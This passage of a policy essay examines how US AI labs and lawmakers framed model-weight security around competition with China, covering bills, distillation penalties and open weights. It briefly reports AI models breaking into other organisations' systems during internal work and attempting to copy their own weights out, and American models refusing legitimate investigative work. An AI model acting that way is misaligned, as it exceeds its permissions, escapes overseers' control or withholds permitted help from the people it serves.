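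The proposal also fits poorly with its own complaint that the Communist Party sees violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". OpenAI argued in its defence that its models learn patterns from works without reproducing them. DeepSeek could make much the same argument about learning from ChatGPT's answers, although it would also have to explain breaching OpenAI's terms.

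Commercial interest explains this document better than a change of view about theft does, because so much of what OpenAI requested would not make its weights safer. The company may still have believed what it wrote about China. But it had good reason to use the administration's language, since its policy chief, Chris Lehane, found Trump's officials "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. OpenAI kept using similar wording in a security paper for its programme of partnerships with other countries, where its first guiding principle was to extend and maintain "our technology leadership".

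### Anthropic in 2023 and 2025

Anthropic (2025) had sent its submission a week earlier, on 6 March. The submission began by supporting the effort to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership" in AI. Anthropic's July 2023 post had mentioned neither China nor an American lead.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave lab security its own section and its own argument. Training a frontier model takes chips that export controls deny to some countries, so a country that steals a model gets what the controls were meant to withhold. Anthropic concluded that the theft of a single frontier model could significantly harm the whole system of controls. It also thought the controls made models more attractive to steal, as Matheny had argued in 2024. The section mentioned "adversaries" and "bad actors" but not China, which Anthropic named elsewhere in the submission. It described both theft and misuse as dangers.

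| Subject | Anthropic's request in July 2023 | Anthropic's request in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection inside labs | Two-party control over the systems that build and run models | NIST standards for the computers that train and run models |
| Sharing information | Partnership like that for critical infrastructure | Classified and unclassified channels between labs and intelligence agencies |
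| Government purchasing | Security rules for suppliers, with wider regulation possible later | Security requirements for systems the government uses, as an incentive |
| Foreign AI programmes | None | Make intelligence on them a top priority |

Most of the 2023 measures reappear in some form. The main addition is intelligence on rivals, which follows from the competition argument, as does the request for quicker security clearances. The main omission is the prospect of mandatory security for every lab, which an administration hostile to regulation was unlikely to welcome. The changes seem to have been made to suit the audience, and one of the smaller requests supports that reading. Anthropic wanted a government study of the security needed to keep control of "highly agentic models", meaning models that act on their own for long periods. It presented this worry about losing control of AI as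 a matter of national security.

The rest of the submission is hard to explain as a bid for lighter regulation. Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It had also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, and thought developers should have to test their models if evidence of critical risks emerged.

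Anthropic's other requests served its business as well as its argument. It called for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and wider government use of AI. It also urged stricter chip controls, which would slow its Chinese competitors. These included a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China and a lower limit on the number of chips some countries could order without review. The limit was then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million.

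Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that his view changed. In July 2026 he wrote for the company that his primary concern was authoritarian governments building more powerful models than those of the United States, and that he had held his positions on this "consistently for many years". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* supports this claim, since it proposed that allied democracies advance quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The 2023 post fits the claim less well, because it didn't mention the concern although it was an obvious place to do so. The company could have left out a rival's name for diplomatic reasons, so the omission doesn't prove that the concern came later.

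Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the same month he also called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. Compulsory tests would bind Anthropic too, although they might burden smaller competitors more.

Anthropic said afterwards that many of the Action Plan's recommendations reflected its submission, though it still called for strict export controls and transparency standards. The plan's offer of help from the intelligence agencies resembles what Anthropic wanted, but OpenAI had requested something similar, and the administration may have come up with the idea independently.

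### Safety groups and conservatives

Safety groups addressed the same audience with less money and fewer allies in the White House. The Center for AI Policy, which had attacked Altman five months earlier, opened its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) by agreeing with the White House that the right policies could "solidify" America's position as the leader in AI. It then argued that current AI was insecure and unreliable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research non-profit, described its aims in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) as building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt.

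People writing to the White House are likely to open with something it has said, so these openings are evidence of adapting to the audience and very weak evidence of a change in belief. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which the leading labs fund, did not open this way, but described its work to the same office that week as managing "national security and public safety risks".

Nevo's change of emphasis is better documented. He stressed misuse in 2024 and the defense of American assets in his later proposal. He may have made the change for a Washington readership, but he has not said so publicly. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, who is a critic of the race story, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Her remark explains why a group might change its pitch, but it doesn't show that any particular group did.

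Some influential people did not need to change their argument. Like Aschenbrenner, they cared which country led in AI because they expected it to be dangerous. Transformer describes a circle around the Biden administration who believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would keep its advantage. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford before he worked on technology policy in the White House and then led RAND. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both RAND and CSET. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder and funds the writer's post, so the article implicates the publication's own backer.

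In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood warned the House Select Committee on the CCP about the theft of model weights. He is AI director at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked him whether Congress should strengthen the government's AI institute, which safety advocates had been trying to save a year earlier. Mahmood said it should receive $50–100 million a year, according to the committee's Democrats. His think tank doesn't sell models, so it doesn't share the AI companies' commercial motive, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he was presenting a different fear as a concern about China.

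### China as an argument against regulation

The investor Marc Andreessen used China in arguments both for and against government control of AI labs. In March 2024, while arguing online with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, he called American labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and wrote that the government must nationalise OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). He probably meant the demand as ridicule, since he opposes most AI regulation. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets. That same year Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign against SB 1047, and the campaign's website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Light regulation would do little to preserve the American lead if Chinese spies were already inside the labs.

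Transformer gives other examples of companies citing China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and its chief executive has said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its stated purposes is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

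This is the firmest evidence that companies choose the argument for its effect, because campaign spending is meant to persuade. But these campaigns were about regulation, and none called for better lab security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. Anthropic and Nvidia also drew different conclusions from the race, each suited to its own business. Anthropic concluded that Washington should allow fewer chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, concluded that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

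### Academic criticism of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, challenges the argument most directly, calling the idea of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article, traced how technology companies, investors and foundations promoted the idea and which policies they used it to support. Their account begins in 2017, when China's government said it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American consultants and defence companies responded by describing a contest as important as the space race. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in military spending on AI.

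Transformer also compares the story with Chinese policy. AI+, the Chinese government's most comprehensive published plan for AI, does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore" ways to develop AGI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious attempt at AGI would require. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warned that American racing could provoke it to start.

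Tracing who made a claim and who profited from it can show that American companies spread the story, but not how much they influenced officials who had their own intelligence reports. The story started with a Chinese plan, so Americans did not invent the rivalry, but they added the belief that the winner would gain a lasting and decisive advantage. A published plan is limited evidence of what a secretive government intends, although a national computing project would be difficult to hide.

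*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, examines the race with China as an argument for removing safety rules. Abiri accepts that national security matters but disputes that deregulation delivers it. He rejects the assumptions that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down, and that racing makes a country safer. His evidence includes the gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He concludes that the argument survives because it serves companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories. The shrinking gap could be used to argue for or against securing labs, since a lead that disappears within months may not be worth guarding, but theft and copying may be part of the reason it disappeared.

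*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina coded their sentences for excessive faith in technology or resistance to it, then scored how one-sided each text was, using the difference between the two totals and the ratio of the smaller to the larger. He found that faith in technology generally increased after ChatGPT's launch, that executives became more polarised, and that they often admitted risks only to introduce a technological remedy. This supports the idea that executives' public arguments change over time. However, he didn't measure talk about China, the sample is small, and he describes the scores as rough guides, not measures of what anyone believes.

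Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, base their argument about military AI on the history of nuclear risk. They cite Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for analysing nuclear risk, and who held that in a democracy experts measure a risk and public institutions decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over that decision by invoking both an arms race and speculative existential risks. They say the two arguments work together and both leave too much power with the labs. They are right that someone other than a lab should decide how much risk the public bears, which was also RAND's case for shared security levels. But they treat safety groups and companies as close allies, which is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Policy's attacks on Altman.

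The main reply to these critics is that Chinese espionage is real. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage. Even if China does not believe in AGI and regards AI as something like electricity, it still has commercial reasons to steal technology such as Google's chip designs. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism weakens the claim that a short American lead would be decisive, but not the claim that China has the means and motive to steal. Both arguments for lab security can also apply to the same theft, since a stolen model could shorten the American lead and help someone make a weapon.

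That reply covers only some of the requests that companies justified by citing China. Evidence of espionage is a good reason to share threat intelligence with labs or write standards for their data centres, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI should be free to train on copyrighted books or whether California may require safety tests.

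## Proposals against theft, and whom they protect

If a model is both dangerous and ahead of its Chinese rivals, the catastrophic-risk and competition arguments both support guarding its weights. The shift from the first argument to the second should therefore have mattered least for technical security, though it still affected which models and which thieves the proposals covered. It mattered more for staff, because fear of China led senators to ask about employees' nationality. For open-weight models, the two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions.

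### The NSA's playbook

On 11 June 2025, two Republicans and two Democrats in the U.S. House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have directed the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House China committee, argued for it on grounds of competition, saying "the U.S. must win the AI race", as MeriTalk reported.

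The bill's definitions drew more on the catastrophic-risk argument. They covered AI that the NSA's director judged would pose a "grave national security threat" if a hostile group obtained it. The examples were systems that matched or exceeded human experts in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. The NSA would also have identified which levels of security needed substantial government involvement, and described a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government facility. Aschenbrenner had wanted the government to run something like that project, but the bill required only a description. The sponsors added that this part authorised no regulation.

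On 19 November 2025, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), which called for security guidance instead of a playbook. Young said American leadership in technology "depends on our ability to protect it", according to MeriTalk. A month later, Congress included a shorter instruction to the NSA in the annual defence policy law, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) records.

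| Question | House bill, June 2025 | Section 6601, enacted December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI? | AI whose abilities would make its theft a grave threat | AI technologies in general, with a focus on advanced ones |
| Which thieves? | States and other well-resourced groups | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Which assets? | Models, weights, architectures and methods | Anything that would help adversaries make progress or compromise a system |
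| Government-run secure facility? | The NSA would describe one | Not mentioned |
| Deadline? | Final report within 270 days | None in the section |

In the earlier example, Model B, which is dangerous but matched by an unpublished Chinese model, fits the House definition well. Model A, which is harmless but nine months ahead, fits it only if the director counts losing a lead as a grave threat. Section 6601 instead gives Model A priority, because only Model A would help China make progress.

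The danger test may have been dropped because section 6601 was drafted as an amendment to an existing law about the NSA's AI Security Center, which the NSA (2026) now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. A change of argument between June and December can't explain it, since the sponsors of both bills spoke about American leadership. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that would give the centre more functions.

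No lab has to follow the NSA's guidance or help write it. The government pays to produce the guidance, and a lab pays only to implement the advice it chooses to follow. The public benefits too, since the same defences keep out most criminals. But companies that ignore the guidance may be the ones with the weakest security.

### Rules for companies that sell to the Pentagon

Congress has been firmer with the Defense Department's suppliers. Section 1513 of the same law requires the department to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys, weighing costs against benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the framework will become part of the department's purchasing rules, so it will bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the military. In 2023,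 Anthropic had suggested using government purchasing this way.

Contractors bear the cost first, though they can try to recover it in their prices. The main beneficiary is the military. Lawfare describes the purpose as reducing the department's risks from adopting AI, which is a buyer's concern. A lab that sells nothing to the Pentagon takes on no new duty, however dangerous its models are or however far they are ahead of competitors' models.

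In June 2026, the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed wider coverage for the same group of companies, those that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), defines the security incidents that would concern the department. They include theft of weights by anyone, the use of insiders by a foreign adversary such as China, a model's own attempt to copy its weights out of the company's systems, and newly discovered abilities related to biological weapons.

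RAND's latest technical advice, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from an existing federal catalogue and thinks a company can introduce them step by step in six to 12 months. This would be useful progress under the catastrophic-risk argument, since a criminal gang could sell a dangerous model to anyone, but it would fall short under the competition argument because SL3 would not stop a leading state agency.

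### Military-grade security

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks companies can't defend themselves against such agencies. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, a 2025 article for the website War on the Rocks, he proposed three tiers of regulation.

- Low-risk models would remain unregulated, apart from minimal public disclosure.
- Intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety tests, and the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.
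- High-risk models would need data centres that the government audits, staff with federal vetting and clearance, and a new classification system that treats models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

Arnold mentioned misuse and loss of control, but gave at least as much weight to the possibility that China would develop AGI first and gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". He cited Gladstone AI's findings that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that hackers could reconstruct a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. The second finding is less alarming than it sounds because it covers only a small model's architecture, not its weights.

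Arnold's main reason for guarding models is to keep the United States' lead over China, but his tiers do not follow from it. He would sort models by how dangerous they are, based on their autonomy, their planning ability, how well they preserve their goals under adversarial conditions, and their potential for both civilian and harmful use. A harmless model nine months ahead of China's could then be rated low-risk and go unguarded, though the United States would lose its lead if the model were stolen. Arnold might reply that any model so far ahead will have some of these traits. That may be true of the most capable models, but his proposal then depends on the dangerous models continuing to be the same ones that give the United States its lead.

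Taxpayers would bear part of the cost. Arnold suggested presenting security spending as "a strategic co-investment by the government" that would strengthen the leading labs financially. This makes the plan easier for labs to accept, but it also uses public money to help companies that are already ahead. He did not estimate the amount. He called the House bill a critical first step and added that the NSA would need help from the FBI, which is responsible for catching spies on American soil.

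### Models that nobody outside the lab has seen

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that these internal models were the most valuable targets for theft. It cited estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind, and said a stolen model could have value beyond its immediate use.

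1. Chinese hackers steal an unreleased model.
2. Chinese developers distil it into smaller, cheaper models, as DeepSeek did with its own R1.
3. They use those models to compete with American companies at lower prices, without having paid for the research or the chips behind the original.
4. If the stolen model can automate AI research, they also use it to develop its successors.

Step 2 still takes advanced chips, because the thief has to run the large model to produce training examples, but it takes far fewer than training that model would.

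The author wanted the government to learn what internal models can do, share intelligence about attackers, and publish voluntary guidelines modeled on its biosafety manual for laboratories. The author also wanted AI designated a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for helping companies. The government would do most of this work, and companies could decline its advice. Because Biden's reporting requirement had ended, the government would have to ask companies what their internal models can do.

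The Republican senator Jim Banks took up the same problem in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' systems during internal work. In a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he published as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he asked how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models and how developers planned to contain such models. Answering either question requires knowing what a lab has built and where it keeps it, so the incidents gave Banks a second reason, besides his worry about China, to want that information.

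### Secrets that staff carry in their heads

Protecting methods requires different security from protecting weights, because researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's levels to methods and identified 44 ways to steal them. Six were new, including listening to staff at social events, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The experts they consulted ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the most important threat. They also judged that even amateurs could use some routes, such as social engineering and former employees.

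The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that each person knows only what the job requires. The study's fourth level, designed to stop the routine work of leading state agencies, adds several rules for staff:

- two people, or a team, must be present for anyone to use the most sensitive methods;
- staff must report certain relationships and follow strict rules on international travel;
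- the company reviews publications and social media use;
- staff take compulsory holidays, so that irregularities can surface while someone else does their work;
- remote work is allowed only from approved, fixed locations.

These measures apply to everyone with access, whatever their nationality. They slow researchers' work and reduce their privacy, and outsiders lose some of the research that labs would otherwise publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, and think a lab may need government help at the highest levels. They do not judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, and they allow that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second.

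The competition argument is the stronger reason to accept these burdens, since few thieves outside a rival AI industry could use a stolen method. The study notes that some methods might make dangerous abilities easier to obtain, so the catastrophic-risk argument still applies to those, but it would cover fewer secrets.

### The Grassley–Banks letters

On 29 April 2026 Senator Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) contains the standard text of the letter. The senators wrote that China "will do whatever it takes to overtake U.S. AI leadership", asked nine questions and requested answers by 26 May.

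Several of the questions would be relevant whoever the thief was. The senators asked how each company vetted staff and monitored those with privileged access, how many people could reach the weights, and how that number had changed. They also asked whether the company would tell the government if it suspected a foreign theft, or if one of its own models tried to copy weights out. In two questions about nationality, they asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them could reach the weights or closely related assets, and which roles, if any, the company closed to them.

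Axios noted in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* that the senators were looking at insiders as well as hackers and had asked what help from Congress would be useful. The senators did not propose a ban, but a company that has to list the roles it closes to Chinese nationals may conclude that they expect it to close some.

As evidence for treating nationality as a risk, the letter cited the conviction of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, and an April 2025 report, apparently Gladstone AI's. The report found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that the Communist Party puts pressure on those who work on frontier AI abroad. It judged people with family or money in China particularly vulnerable.

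If that is right, nationality is a poor measure of the risk. An American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese national with no close relatives there, but the senators' count would include only the second. Extending the count to everyone the report considers vulnerable would mean sorting employees, many of them Americans, by ancestry and family. People the Chinese state coerces are also its victims, but the letter offers them no protection, such as a confidential way to report a threat to a relative.

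### Vetting by nationality and controls for everyone

Nevo's example of 50 employees with access to the weights allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Suppose 20 of the 50 are Chinese nationals and employees act independently. In the first case, each of the 50 has a 2% chance of being willing to steal. In the second, the senators' suspicion is justified and the chance rises to 5% for Chinese nationals. All these numbers are invented.

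| Rule | Chance of enough willing thieves, if everyone is equally reliable | The same, if Chinese nationals are 2.5 times as likely to steal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 50 can open the weights | 64% | 80% |
| Bar the 20 Chinese nationals | 45% | 45% |
| Require two people, bar nobody | 26% | 48% |
| Require two people and bar the 20 | 12% | 12% |

A theft takes one willing insider where anyone can act alone, and two where the company requires two-person control. If everyone is equally reliable, barring the 20 Chinese nationals helps only because fewer people have access, and barring any other 20 people would help as much. If Chinese nationals are riskier, the ban does about as well as two-person control. But the figure for two-person control overstates the risk of theft, since the two willing thieves would have to find each other and work together. Combining the two rules works best,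 so the competition argument can still support a ban for the most sensitive roles.

Assuming that insiders act independently makes two-person control look stronger than it may be, because an intelligence service could deliberately recruit two employees. Two-person control also doesn't protect methods that a researcher has memorised, so a lab has to rely on compartments to limit who learns them. If a lab bars Chinese researchers and dismisses those who already know its methods, it creates former employees with a grievance, and experts thought that even the least capable attackers could feasibly work through former employees.

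The larger drawback of a ban is the loss of researchers. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had credited immigrants with much of the American lead in AI. The size of the loss would depend on the share of Chinese nationals on each lab's research staff, and the companies' answers to the senators would be the best evidence of that share. If it is large, a strict ban could slow American labs and send experienced people to their Chinese competitors, which would harm the lead that the ban is meant to protect. A supporter of the competition argument has to weigh that loss against the thefts prevented. For the catastrophic-risk argument, a ban on one nationality is too narrow, since an American with a grudge can leak a dangerous model too.

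Clearance requirements can exclude foreign researchers without mentioning China. The United States generally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so Arnold's requirement for high-risk models would shut out most British, Indian and Canadian researchers along with Chinese ones, unless the government made exceptions. Officials have restricted customers' access more directly by nationality. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

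### When the owner publishes the weights

Every measure discussed so far assumes that the company wants to keep its weights secret. But a company can also publish them, and the House bill would not have counted that as theft, which it defined as "unauthorized" acquisition. The NSA could have judged a model to be a grave threat in hostile hands and helped its owner guard it, and the owner could still have posted it online. Under the catastrophic-risk argument, it makes little sense to protect such a model from theft but let its owner publish it.

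Biden's 2023 order had asked the Commerce Department to study AI models with widely available weights, and its telecommunications agency, NTIA, responded in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considers marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. The agency also wrote that open weights let more people take part in AI research, reduce a few large companies' control of the market, and let users keep their data to themselves.

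NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government gather evidence, set thresholds, measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. The timing is a weakness for anyone who fears catastrophe, because NTIA itself warned that proof of a serious danger might appear only after a developer had built or released the model. By then a restriction could stop new releases but not recall old ones. If NTIA's approach failed, victims of misuse would suffer the harm, while developers and their users would have had the benefits.

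The Action Plan a year later also left the decision with developers, but it differed from NTIA's report on what the government should do next. In the AGORA text, the Trump administration wrote that the country needs "leading open models founded on American values", and it set no threshold at which the government would stop supporting them. The plan also directed NTIA, which had recommended watching open models for danger, to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

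Supporters of the competition argument have to weigh the influence gained abroad by releasing open-source models against the help those models give China. An article in The Cipher Brief provides some evidence of that help. It says the Chinese military already uses American open-source models, and cites this to show that the military would also use stolen ones. But the military has no need to steal a model that an American company gives away.

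A dispute over closed models provides some evidence on the other side. In Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators warned in August that users at home and abroad might turn to Chinese models if the government could cut off American ones without warning. They reported that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order to Anthropic, and that a company investigating a break-in by an OpenAI model had to use a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the work. The share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior, and the second example is a single case. Still, both support publishing American models, since no government can switch off a downloaded copy and a user can remove its refusals. Removing refusals would have helped the investigators, but it is also what people worried about catastrophic risk fear.

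Publishing Model A, the harmless one, would give Chinese labs nine months of progress. An official who wants to preserve the American lead would try to prevent that, while one who fears mass harm would have no objection. Publishing Model B would not reduce the lead, because a Chinese lab already has its equal, and it might win foreign users. The first official would therefore allow it, but the second would not, because terrorists and criminals don't have access to the unpublished Chinese model. A compromise that kept each new model closed until rivals caught up would protect the American lead, but Model B would be published immediately.

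## Proposals against copying and foreign access, and whom they protect

A lab that keeps its weights secret still sells its models' answers, and rivals can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. The White House commitments of July 2023 did not address customers who do this. The closest measure that year was in Biden's executive order, which called for cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. By 2026 members of Congress wanted to punish foreign companies for distillation and let competing American labs share information about suspicious customers. The Commerce Department had also tried, for eighteen days, to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

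### The Model Theft Act

On 15 April 2026 two House Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It is aimed at "model extraction attacks", meaning unauthorised querying of a closed American model to build or improve another model. Querying counts as an attack if it does any one of three things:

- it gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
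- it uses fraudulent or misrepresented credentials;
- it breaks terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the answers.

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, the use of several accounts together, or queries that matched another model's development schedule. The bill as introduced would work in five steps.

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of State and the agencies that oversee export policy would determine which foreign companies had carried out such attacks, and which had sold access through networks of fraudulent accounts. They would also look for help from foreign governments.
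2. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress and publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks.
3. The State Department would name offenders on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
4. Also within 210 days, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders and their affiliates to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to export to a company on that list.
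5. The president could use emergency powers under a 1977 law to freeze offenders' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

The penalties are less certain than the title suggests, because the committee could vote against blacklisting a company and the president could decline to act. The vote in step 4, read literally, covers only attackers whom officials identify after finishing the first assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days, officials would have 30 days to identify attackers before the vote. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the vote without this limit, so the drafters may not have intended it.

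The bill also doesn't seem to cover the theft of weights. Its preamble lists weights among the things an extraction attack can acquire, but its definition of an attack requires querying the model, which a hacker who copies the file doesn't do. Hacking and trade secret laws already apply to that hacker.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, and sent it to the full House on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

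In August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a similar measure, the BLADE Act. Under that bill, the Commerce Department would impose export controls on the companies on a public list and the Treasury would impose financial sanctions, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). These penalties seem more automatic than those in the House bill.

The BLADE Act came closer to becoming law in the autumn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists it among four bills whose provisions lawmakers were circulating for inclusion in the annual defence policy law. In early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The BLADE Act was not among them, although Scott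 is one of its chief sponsors. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. The effort may survive the change of majority, since members of both parties support penalties for distillation.

### Who gains from the penalties and who pays

The House bill would protect American companies that keep their models closed, but not those that publish their weights. The protection doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is, so it would cover the harmless Model A and the dangerous Model B from the earlier example equally. The protected companies' interest is partly commercial, because almost free Chinese models undercut the revenue they need to pay for data centres and staff, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*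 points out.

FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) endorses the bill because distillation lets Chinese labs get around chip controls. FDD Action expects the penalties to make attacks "cost more than they yield", but whether they do depends on what an offender has to lose.

If Nvidia resumed selling China the most advanced chip it could license, Alibaba might give up distillation to protect those sales. In June 2026 Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In February Anthropic had attributed 16 million exchanges to three other Chinese labs. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Alibaba, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia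 has since halted sales of its most advanced licensable chip to China.

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has much less to lose from a blacklist because it was already on the Entity List when the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused it of distillation in September. A blacklist is a stronger deterrent for companies that can still buy American technology, so the stricter chip controls that Congress is considering would weaken the threat. The president's power to freeze property would still frighten a company that wants foreign customers or investors.

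These restrictions would also hurt American companies that use Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If the president barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, American companies could no longer pay to use its servers or negotiate a licence with it, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

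Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) criticises the bill's definition of an attack because breaking a company's terms of service is enough to meet it. These terms are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. The bill's "entities of concern" also include any foreign company that carries out an attack, not only those from China or Russia, so a Canadian start-up that trained a small chatbot on ChatGPT's answers could qualify, even if it used its own name and credit card. The Center would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities.

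Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, distinguishes fraud from distillation in much the same way. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer can turn answers into training data, and that even a ban that worked would protect two or three frontier labs and harm every other developer. He thinks the government already has the legal powers to punish fraud, and expects such measures to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

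Punishing only fraud would spare the Canadian start-up, but it would also spare a Chinese lab that openly bought access through a foreign subsidiary and then trained on the answers. The American company could close the account or sue for breach of contract, but the government would have no penalty to add. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on whether the government aims to punish dishonesty or to preserve the American lead.

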